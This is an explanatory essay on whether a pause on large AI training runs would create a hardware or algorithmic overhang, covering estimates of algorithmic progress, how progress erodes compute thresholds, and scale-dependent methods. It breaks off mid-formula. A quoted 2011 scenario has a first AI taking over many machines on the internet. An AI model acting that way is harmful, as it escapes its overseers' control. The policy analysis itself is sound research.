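# Algorithmic research during an AI training pause and the overhang it may create

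## What is the overhang objection to pausing AI training?

A training pause is a temporary ban on AI training runs above a set size. Campaigners and some AI researchers have called for one since 2023, mainly to give safety research and governments time to catch up with the technology. The overhang objection is that such a ban would backfire. Chips and training methods would keep improving during the pause, and once it ended, developers could put all of those gains into one enormous training run. AI capabilities would then jump suddenly instead of rising in smaller steps, which the objectors think is more dangerous.

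### Training runs, compute and the sources of progress

A language model is a program that predicts text using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. In a training run, the developer feeds the program text, measures how wrong each prediction is, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of repetitions, the program predicts well and has also gained abilities such as answering questions and writing software. Further stages of training, usually shorter, then turn it into a usable assistant.

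All of this is arithmetic, so developers can count it. One arithmetic operation on a chip is a FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. "Compute" means the computing power used to train, test or run a model. A common rule of thumb is that the main training stage takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, and spends 40% of its time on useful work, would need roughly 475 years to finish this run. Ten thousand such chips would need about two and a half weeks. This is why the largest runs happen in big data centres, and why people who want to restrain AI so often propose limiting the size of training runs.

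Developers have three ways to make the next model better than the last. They can spend more, which buys more chips or more time on them. They can use better chips, which perform more operations for each dollar. Or they can use better algorithms, a loose term that takes in improved training recipes and better data as well as new model designs, and that reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. The three multiply:

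effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

In a hypothetical example, a developer triples its training budget, buys chips that perform 1.5 times as many operations per dollar, and adopts methods that are twice as efficient. The new run has nine times the effective compute of the old one. A cap on the size of training runs limits the physical FLOP in a single run, which is the budget multiplied by the operations per dollar. The cap does not directly stop chips from getting cheaper or methods from getting more efficient, and the overhang argument is based on this limitation.

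### What the 2023 letter would have stopped

Pausing AI training became a subject of public debate in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs did not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. By early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

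The letter would have restricted almost nothing else. The signatories said they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", and they wanted labs to turn their research towards making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. They did not distinguish this research from research that makes training cheaper. They also did not ask for any limit on chips. They wanted regulators to track "large pools of computational capability", but tracking who buys chips does not stop companies from designing, manufacturing and selling more of them.

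Critics immediately pointed out that "more powerful than GPT-4" is not a measurable quantity. Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some number of operations, on the grounds that total training computation is a good proxy for a system's power. The institute's staff confirmed that the proposal would not affect AI research in general or products already on the market, and that it concerned a very small pool of developers. They also conceded that the governance work they hoped for would take longer than six months. This matters for the overhang objection because whatever accumulates during a pause keeps accumulating until the pause ends.

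### Where the word comes from

The term "overhang" is older than the proposal to pause AI training, and it first described something rather different. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg examined a then-popular forecast that computers would soon match the brain's processing power, that software of human-level intelligence would follow within two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060.

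Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post, argues that human-level AI would arrive fairly smoothly if it came early, while hardware was the bottleneck, and abruptly if it came late, because the software was missing. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will run on about the biggest machine its builders can afford. They will have little computing power to spare for extra copies, and further growth will have to wait for more chips. If the bottleneck is a missing idea, computers will keep getting cheaper past the point where they could have run such an AI, while nobody knows how to write it. When somebody works it out, the world will have far more hardware than one such AI needs, and its owners can immediately run many copies, or faster or larger versions. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang".

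Sandberg also suggested remedies, and versions of two of them appear in the present argument. One was to work on the software problem sooner, so that ideas kept pace with hardware. The other was to slow Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, though Sandberg wondered who would want to do that.

The phrase had spread by 2011, when the blog post *Future technology merger or trainwreck* quoted a version in which the first AI runs on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needs and can take over many other machines on the internet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, Bostrom reasoned that faster hardware progress means a larger overhang when machine intelligence arrives, and so a faster explosion of capability. He also expected that people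 would have less chance to respond during the transition, and that small projects, which he thought would be less careful about safety, would be more likely to develop machine intelligence first. By 2018 the term was established enough to have a reference entry, AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), which defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software does.

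Some readers of Bostrom found this hard to believe. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, one commenter asked why a project would reach human-level AI on very little hardware if hardware was cheap and helpful, since the builders would surely have bought more already. Another thought any such overhang had probably been used up. These are natural replies to the 2010 argument, in which hardware sits unused only because nobody knows how to put it to work. A pause is different because developers would know how to use the extra chips, but the law would forbid it.

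The term "overhang" changed meaning when it entered the pause debate. Sandberg used it for surplus chips that would run copies of a finished AI once a discovery made that AI possible. In the pause debate, it means surplus chips that would be used to train a larger AI than any before it once a ban ended. The older worry still partly applies, because chips that have finished training a model can then run many copies of it.

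Sandberg's first remedy has also been used as an argument for moving fast. The website If Anyone Builds It describes and rejects this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*. The argument is that if the smartest AIs always use a large share of the world's hardware, no backlog of unused chips can form, and change stays gradual enough for people to adapt. The page reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason in 2023 for the company to move fast, but that he then set out to build much more computing hardware. The objection to a pause applies the same reasoning in reverse, holding that a ban on using the hardware creates the backlog that constant use would prevent.

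### Hardware overhang and algorithmic overhang

A pause can create two kinds of overhang, which writers often confuse. A hardware overhang, also called a compute overhang, is a stock of chips that accumulate or improve during the pause and that developers can all use for training once it ends. An algorithmic overhang is a set of better methods that researchers find during the pause and that nobody has yet applied in a large training run. The confusion goes back at least to LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry from 2012 or earlier that defines the term as a situation where new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. That definition describes a surplus of chips that developers can suddenly use better because of new algorithms.

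Better algorithms and extra chips have different effects while a ban is in force. Imagine a ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest run to date. Over some years, researchers make training ten times as efficient. A developer can use the new methods immediately in a legal run and get a model that would once have taken 10^26 FLOP, so that improvement arrives gradually during the pause. Developers can't use the extra chips in any single legal run. If the ban then ends and a developer can afford a run of 10^27 FLOP, the first new model has a hundred times the effective compute of the last one trained under the ban. In this example, all of that increase comes from chips and money.

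Better methods can still accumulate in two ways. First, some may give a small advantage in small experiments but a large one in large runs, so their full value would stay hidden until large runs are legal again. Second, if governments set the threshold well below the size of the biggest existing models, better methods would first have to bring models trained under the threshold up to the level of those existing models. Until then, the best model in the world would stay the same even as researchers learned more about how to surpass it.

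### The objection, premise by premise

The pause debate itself took place in September 2023, when Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a series of essays on the question by forecasters, researchers and activists. According to the best-known summary, Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), participants broadly agreed on what a successful pause would look like. Governments would ban "frontier" models, for example those with more training compute than GPT-4, and would enforce the ban by monitoring high-performance chips. Smaller models would stay legal, perhaps under a regulator. Participants disagreed about whether this could work and whether it would do any good.

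Written out in full, the overhang objection has five premises.

1. A training pause stops only training runs above a set size.
2. Other work continues: theory, small experiments, chip design and chip production.
3. Governments cannot monitor that other work well enough to restrict it.
4. When the pause ends, developers can use the accumulated gains at once.
5. A sudden rise in capability is more dangerous than a gradual rise to the same level.

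If all five hold, a pause exchanges a gradual rise for a sudden and more dangerous one.

Few people assert every claim on the list. Alexander asserts some of them, and so does Nora Belrose, the AI researcher who made the debate's fullest case against a pause.

| Premise | Alexander | Belrose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Only large runs stop | Describes this as common ground in the debate | Agrees, and expects many countries to stay out of the pause altogether |
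| 2. Other work continues | Algorithms slow "very slightly"; hardware does not slow at all | Chip development continues, because chips have too many other uses for a ban to be politically feasible |
| 3. Governments cannot monitor it | Does not assert this; thinks regulators can plausibly control supercomputers at home | Predicts illegal labs that rent chips abroad, and legal ones that exploit loopholes |
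| 4. The gains are usable at once | Companies rush to build new AIs, in "one giant jump" | Better chips become available for training immediately if the ban ends all at once |
| 5. Sudden is worse | Gradual progress "seems safer", since people can debug simpler systems first | Puts almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI in sudden-jump scenarios |

Alexander and Belrose differ more on the second premise than they appear to. Alexander names both hardware and algorithms as sources of progress, and thinks a pause would barely slow algorithmic research because researchers would lose only some of the big models on which they test new ideas. Taken at face value, that implies both kinds of overhang, yet Alexander's description of the jump itself mentions only hardware improvements. Belrose focuses on hardware even more, treating a typical pause proposal as one that halts AI software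 progress while hardware progress continues. The overhang in Belrose's argument therefore comes almost entirely from chips, with a projected gain of at least sixteenfold over ten years. Some of that gain would arrive during the pause, since cheaper chips let existing models do more work on each question. Belrose's argument doesn't support the claim that secretly stockpiled algorithms would suddenly be released after a pause.

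Neither Belrose nor Alexander clearly states the third premise, that nobody can police small experiments and ideas. Belrose predicts instead that people will evade the ban on large runs, in hidden labs or through a narrow legal definition of a frontier model. Alexander comes closer when discussing a total stop that lasts for decades. As training methods and chips improve, a laptop will eventually be able to train what now takes a data centre, and regulators must then either restrict ordinary computers or give up. The same progress drives the overhang, but this is a separate problem because the ban stops working while it is still in force, whereas in the overhang case it works until it ends.

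On the fourth premise, Belrose grants that governments could shrink the jump by lifting a pause gradually, but doesn't expect them to do so. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Belrose predicts that countries outside the pause would start to catch up, political pressure to end it would mount, and a gradual exit would become hard to arrange. Even a gradual exit would give developers legal access to better hardware faster than if there had been no pause.

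The five premises also don't imply that a pause is worse than no pause, because the extra time a pause provides has some value. Alexander lists more time for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their designers intend) as a real benefit. Alexander calls only the simplest version of a pause, a six-month halt with no plan, "counterproductive", and thinks that short, carefully tailored pauses could improve the odds by a lot. Belrose applies the objection to any pause that real governments are likely to adopt, and adds that alignment researchers would make poor use of the time without strong models to test ideas on. Matthew Barnett, another participant, worried that a pause with no end date might collapse after many years and release all the progress it had held back.

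## How fast does AI improve without larger training runs?

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and its small model gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about the same amount of training compute, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI post by the researcher Anson Ho. The newer model does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, because of better methods and data. The overhang objection assumes that such progress would continue during a pause. The speed of this progress determines how large the overhang could become and how long a limit on training runs would prevent anyone from building a dangerous model.

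### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers infer a training method's efficiency from its results because they can't measure it directly. When a developer trains several models with the same recipe, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same amount to the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tenfold increase adds 10 points, and that a year later a new recipe scores 8 points higher than the old one on the same compute. The old recipe would have needed 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as much compute to gain those 8 points. The new recipe is therefore about 6.3 times as efficient, and that multiple is the year's algorithmic progress.

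A more direct method is to pick a score, find the least compute any model needed to reach it at each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for image recognition. It found that matching AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Hardware improving at its historical rate would have given only an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

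### Estimates from 3× to 60× a year

*The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites published estimates that the compute a language model needs for a given capability falls by 3× to 60× a year. The low estimate comes from a study of older models, and the high one from an analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025.

The older study is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared them on how well they predicted text from two standard collections. They began with a known formula for a model's prediction error:

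error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then treated later models as if they had more parameters and text than they really had, by a factor that grew each year. The estimated rate of progress is the growth in these "effective" quantities that best fits the data. After testing about 90 versions of the formula, they found that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. People usually round this to 3× a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the main stage of training.

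Predicting text is a narrow test, and ordinary benchmarks stop being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, chosen so that a model scores 50% when the two are equal. They then related capability C to training compute F:

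C = k × ln F + b

The number k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, the researchers used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta had trained each family with one recipe at several sizes. Their estimates of k averaged 0.168. Among the best models of each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

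In the same paper, Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held constant, better methods would add about 0.3 units of capability a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The best models gained 0.55 units a year. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, scores 2.65, an improvement that took OpenAI about two and a half years. At 0.3 units a year it would take three and a half years, and across the full range it could take anywhere from two to ten.

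The high figure comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher applied the direct method to models from 2023 to 2025, scoring each by its average on ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, Scher drew a line through the models that had set a new record for the least training compute, and each line gives a rate of progress. A weighted mean of the rates is 57× a year, which the title rounds up, and the median is 16×. Taking other research into account, Scher expected 20× for the following year.

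In a 2026 post for Epoch AI, Ho reviews all of this work and guesses a rate of 10× a year for all stages of training combined, but warns that the guess might be different on another day.

| Source | Evidence | Central figure, per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | About 3× | About 2× to 5× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks on one scale | 6× | 1× to 50× |
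| Scher, 2025 | Least compute per score level, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted mean) | 2× to 200× around Scher's forecast of 20× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ho's judgement of the literature | 10× | 2× to 50× |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The 2024 study covers only the period up to 2023 and excludes everything developers do after pre-training, while Scher's data include reasoning models. These models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, arrived in late 2024, and most of their advantage comes from the stages after pre-training. Ho's review estimates the gain from the early reasoning models at roughly 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

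Another difference is that Scher measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model. Frontier progress is the rate at which the best models would improve if compute stayed the same. Catching up can be much easier because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capability of the model it copied and used 3% of the training compute. Distillation doesn't help the developer of the world's best model, who has no better model to copy. *Rosetta Stone* excluded distilled models from its data because the compute spent on the large model isn't counted in the small model's total.

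Which rate matters during a pause depends on whether somebody has already trained a dangerous model. If so, catch-up progress determines how soon others can reproduce it under the limit. If not, developers working under the limit could build one only through frontier progress, which is probably slower.

Thin data explains most of the rest of the gap. Scher's individual score levels gave rates from about 2× to 30,000× a year, and the lowest rests on two models released five weeks apart. Without the 30,000× level, Scher's weighted mean falls from 57× to about 25×. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected in the comments that a method with such scattered results is unreliable. Shah also thought it would overstate catch-up progress, because developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks and reasoning models shift some computing from training to use.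 But Shah agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up.

The lower estimates also have weaknesses. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, the three LLaMA families imply rates of about 5×, 4× and 20×, and the researchers could not explain why the third was so much higher. The 2024 study treats every lab as having equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out that if the labs with the most compute also have the best methods, the formula credits compute with gains that came from the methods, and the estimate comes out too low. It comes out too high if the labs with less compute have the best methods. Ho conceded in the Epoch AI post that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 study found and, after a recalculation with newer data, gave a much wider interval of 1.5× to 64×.

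It is also unclear where such large gains could come from. At 10× a year, training would have become about a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Ho doubts that the two designs differ by anything like that much. Ho's preferred explanation is that most of the gain came from better data, including text written by other models. Alternatively, some methods may help much more in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) reports a total gain of only about 8× in very small experiments.

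There is enough evidence to say that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling several-fold a year, and that catching up to existing capabilities has probably been faster than 10× a year. The 60× figure depends too heavily on one score level to be the central estimate.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Developers keep the training compute of most leading models secret, so outside researchers have to guess it. Anthropic disclosed some information about its Claude models on 4 December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a post by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports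 that some of these models set new performance records.

According to a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might in future be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. Kaplan added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward).

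This agrees with other recent estimates of how much of AI progress comes from better methods. In the *Rosetta Stone* figures, better methods account for 0.3 of the 0.55 units gained each year, a little over half. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment, puts the share at perhaps 60% to 80%. By contrast, Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute contributed more than better methods did between 2012 and 2023.

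Anthropic didn't give a figure for each model, so nobody can calculate a yearly rate from its disclosure. It also didn't explain which new methods it used or how much each one helped, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 noted in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). A forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), reports Anthropic's clarification that the totals include the later stages of training as well as pre-training. Replying there, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows exceptions, and guessed that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26.

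Anthropic may also be unusual. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese site IT之家, reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though McCandlish has no access to their figures. Even with these reservations, a training pause that banned runs above 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 releases.

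### Falling prices are not a pure measure of algorithms

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold each year. Several things besides better training methods lower this cost, so the figure is not an estimate of algorithmic progress alone, even though it falls in the middle of the other estimates.

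Part of the fall in AI prices comes from cheaper chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing a dollar buys grows by about 1.3× a year. Dividing the 13× annual figure by 1.3 leaves 10×. Competition also pushes companies to accept smaller profits, and engineers find ways to run an existing model on less hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues that tried to remove some of these effects by looking only at open models, where competition keeps prices near cost, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. That left about 3× a year.

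Even a perfect correction would leave a mismatch, because the price of an answer depends on the cost of running a model, while a training pause limits the compute used to train one. Training a smaller model on far more text than usual makes each answer cheaper but the training run larger. This counts as progress in the price trend, even though a cap on training compute might forbid the larger run.

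### How progress erodes a fixed threshold

Better methods raise the capability that a fixed number of FLOP buys. With steady progress, the time before a dangerous model fits under a limit is:

years = log(compute needed today ÷ limit) ÷ log(yearly rate of progress)

Suppose a dangerous model needs 10^26 FLOP today, and governments prudently set the limit a hundred times lower, at 10^24.

| Rate of progress | Time to fall under a 10^25 limit | Time to fall under a 10^24 limit |
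|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6× a year | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10× a year | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 60× a year | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

A hundredfold safety margin therefore lasts between one and four years. Lowering the limit by another factor of ten adds relatively little time, as the difference between the columns shows. The same problem already affects California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which impose safety duties on developers but don't ban anything. Both laws use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. At 6× a year, the lower threshold would offset 15 months of algorithmic progress.

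Barnett describes two resulting problems for governments. They must keep lowering the limit, or developers will be able to train dangerous models legally. They must also monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, because an illegal run needs less hardware each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* illustrates this with an efficiency gain of 3× a year, at which a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024.

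Over a longer pause, algorithmic progress could greatly reduce the hardware needed to train a model of a given capability. A single chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need almost 8,000 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. After five years of progress at 6× a year, an equally capable model would need about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the same chip could train it in a year. At 3× a year, the chip would still need 33 years, but a hundred of them could finish in four months. Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable at some point as training requirements fall, for example once a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

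This long extrapolation is much less reliable than the two-year or four-year one because it assumes that a gain measured in large runs carries over in full to small ones. *Rosetta Stone* had to make this assumption because it lacked the data to test it. If the best methods help less at small scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the erosion slows as the runs shrink.

Erosion also partly weakens the overhang objection. If the largest existing model took 10^26 FLOP to train, the limit is 10^24, and algorithmic efficiency improves 6× a year, developers under the limit need 2.6 years to catch up. After that, each algorithmic gain shows up in legal models. A pause that lasts much longer than 2.6 years would therefore release many of its algorithmic gains before it ended, making the final jump smaller but also weakening the pause.

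### Rates measured without a pause

These rates all come from years in which developers could train models of any size they could afford and run large experiments to find out which ideas worked, so they do not show how fast methods would improve under a ban.

A ban on larger training runs would weaken some sources of past progress. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so small models would have nothing better to learn from once they matched the largest existing ones. Methods that help mainly in large runs would be harder to discover. How much progress would slow depends on how much computing power researchers need for experiments and whether the ban covers those experiments.

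However, McCandlish expects algorithmic progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research, even if training runs grow little. A ban on large runs would still allow existing systems to be used for that work. The historical estimates cannot show whether this speedup would outweigh the slowing effect of a ban, because no developer in the data was working under a cap.

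## Does finding better algorithms require large amounts of computing power?

Researchers looking for better training methods need enough computing power to run experiments large enough to show whether an idea works, and to run many of them. A training pause limits only the size of a single run. It would slow research a great deal if researchers could identify good ideas only in runs above the limit, but very little if smaller experiments were enough. In the latter case, a pause might even speed up research, because chips that would have trained the next large model could run experiments instead.

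### A method whose advantage grows with scale

Some methods save the same proportion of compute in every run, while scale-dependent methods save little in small experiments and much more in large training runs. The best-documented example of a scale-dependent method is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The design it replaced, the LSTM (long short-term memory), processes text one token at a time and compresses everything it has processed into a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can use every earlier token directly.

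With either design, the prediction error falls towards a floor as compute grows, and the part above the floor follows a power law:

error above the floor = a ÷ C^α

Here C is training compute, a is a constant, and α measures how fast extra compute reduces the error. Suppose the new design has a higher α than the old one. The factor by which it cuts the compute bill then depends on C, the amount the old design would have used:

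compute saving = k × C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

If α were 0.08 for the old design and 0.10 for the new one (invented values), the saving would grow as C^0.2, so a run a thousand times larger would have about four times the saving. If the two values of α were equal, the exponent would be zero and the saving would be the same at every scale.

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating these results to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

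Researchers took a small transformer and swapped out its components one at a time, including the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) and the method for tracking word order. Most of these changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, gives 21.7×, but the combined improvement was only 7.9× because the gains overlap. When the researchers removed four post-2017 improvements from a transformer, its error fell with compute at almost the same rate as before, so the benefit of those improvements probably doesn't depend on scale.

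One other change, the training recipe known as Chinchilla, makes little difference in small runs and more in large ones. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Researchers at DeepMind introduced Chinchilla in 2022, showing that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to a typical 2023 compute budget, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and estimated that training had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted a factor of about 2.6. The first two, whose gains depend on scale, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, a developer might have gained only about 20×, less than the 32× expected from a decade of Moore's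 law.

These totals are extrapolations over several orders of magnitude, and small errors in α would change them a lot. The researchers didn't run experiments on training data, and they left out the later stages of training, where developers have made much of their recent progress.

### Would a limit on training runs hide good ideas?

If the MIT results hold, a limit on compute would slow progress in two ways. Methods already in use would stop yielding larger savings each year, because training runs would stop growing. Compute budgets for notable models have grown by about 4.1× a year, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest this growth may explain more of the measured algorithmic progress than new discoveries do. New methods would also be harder to recognise, since an idea that looks useless or harmful in a small test might be valuable in a large run. The researchers conclude that limits on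 compute, including regulatory ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025), a smaller study, reached a similar view. It separated methods that help at any scale from methods that need a lot of compute. Co-author Henry Josephson described the work for Epoch AI's newsletter in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). By his account, the team reviewed successive models from four families (GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek) to see which methods lasted and at what model size they appeared. They then tested several of the methods on a version of GPT-2 cut down to about 165 million parameters. Three methods that work at any scale together gave a 3.5-fold saving in compute. For the transformer at large scale, the team took an estimate of 10× to 50× from the literature. Josephson estimated that perhaps 99% of all past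 gains came from compute-dependent methods.

The experiments support this conclusion less well than the literature review does. The team tested only one size of model, so they couldn't see whether an advantage grows with scale. One of their three methods, FlashAttention, runs faster without reducing the number of operations, so it wouldn't help a developer fit a better model under a limit counted in FLOP.

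Even when a method needs scale to be beneficial, researchers may not need scale to find it. The inventors of the transformer trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight chips. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that its advantage over the LSTM was already 20× to 50× at around 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of a 10^25 limit. The MIT team could see the transformer's steeper curve in models of under 30 million parameters. Researchers can therefore sometimes detect scale dependence by training a method at several small sizes and looking at the slope.

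Extrapolating from small training runs doesn't always work. Kaplan's 2020 advice relied on such an extrapolation, and later researchers traced its error partly to the small size of the models used. Developers followed this wasteful advice until larger experiments corrected it. But those experiments were also far below the limits now under discussion. All the methods in both studies had been shown to work in runs smaller than 10^25 FLOP, so a ban on larger runs would not have prevented their discovery.

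Josephson makes the related point that leading labs may be able to find compute-dependent methods without constant frontier-scale runs, because their "small" experiments use dozens or hundreds of Nvidia H100 chips. A hundred such chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, perform about 10^23 operations in a month. A limit of 10^25 operations would allow experiments a hundred times larger than that, while a limit of 10^22 would rule out even the month-long run. How much a pause slows discovery therefore depends heavily on where governments set the limit.

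Some methods may look bad in small runs and prove useful only above 10^25 FLOP. A pause would hide their value, and nobody has good evidence about how common they are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a model of the extreme case, in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as developers have enough training compute to exploit them. Past that point, even much better algorithms add little until training runs grow. In that case, a pause would slow visible progress and build up a real algorithmic overhang.

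### Davidson's reply about measurement

Scale dependence makes past progress a poor guide to progress under a compute limit, but the size of the error depends on how researchers measured past progress. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of transformers trained with increasing compute, all using mixture-of-experts, a technique that activates only part of the network for each token. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but the same models are a constant 2× as efficient as ordinary transformers, which is a growth rate of zero.

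Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, accepts in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that scale dependence makes it less likely that AI could rapidly improve its own software on a fixed stock of chips, but he thinks the effect is small. AI companies probably compare their latest methods with those of a few months or a year earlier rather than with designs from 2012. Training runs grow far less in that time than over a decade, so their growth inflates the measured gain much less.

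Davidson uses invented numbers to show how a larger training run can raise the measured gain from better algorithms. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3×. To remove the effect of the larger run, it would have to train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain without any growth in compute is 2.5×.

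Developers under a training limit would be in much the same position, because their largest training runs couldn't grow. In Davidson's example, they would keep about three quarters of the measured rate on a logarithmic scale. The real fraction might be much lower or higher, and Davidson asks companies to publish the data needed to determine it. The argument also assumes that researchers would still have discovered the 2026 methods if training runs had stayed at 10^25 FLOP.

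Davidson's comparison is more useful for thinking about a pause than the one with LSTMs, because developers would start from current methods. The MIT figures show that a large part of the progress between 2012 and 2023 depended on larger and larger training runs, but not that researchers working at a fixed, very large scale would run out of improvements.

### How labour and research compute combine

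A limit on single runs leaves open how much total research compute matters. Ryan Greenblatt offered a simple model in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety research group:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here means how fast the researchers work. Progress doubles if everybody works twice as fast and has twice the compute for experiments, but rises by less than half if only one of the two doubles. The formula gives the speed of progress at one moment and doesn't account for ideas tending to get harder to find.

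If a government cut research compute to a tenth and researchers kept working at the same pace, progress would fall to 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of its former speed. Researchers would have to work 5.4 times as fast to bring progress back to 90% of its former speed, and 6.6 times as fast to restore it fully. If they worked ten times as fast, progress would be 26% faster than before the cut.

Greenblatt guessed the exponents and considers quite different ones plausible. The results are very sensitive to this choice, and they change again if labour and compute are poor substitutes. Economists describe that case with a formula such as

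speed = 1 ÷ (0.55/labour + 0.45/research compute)

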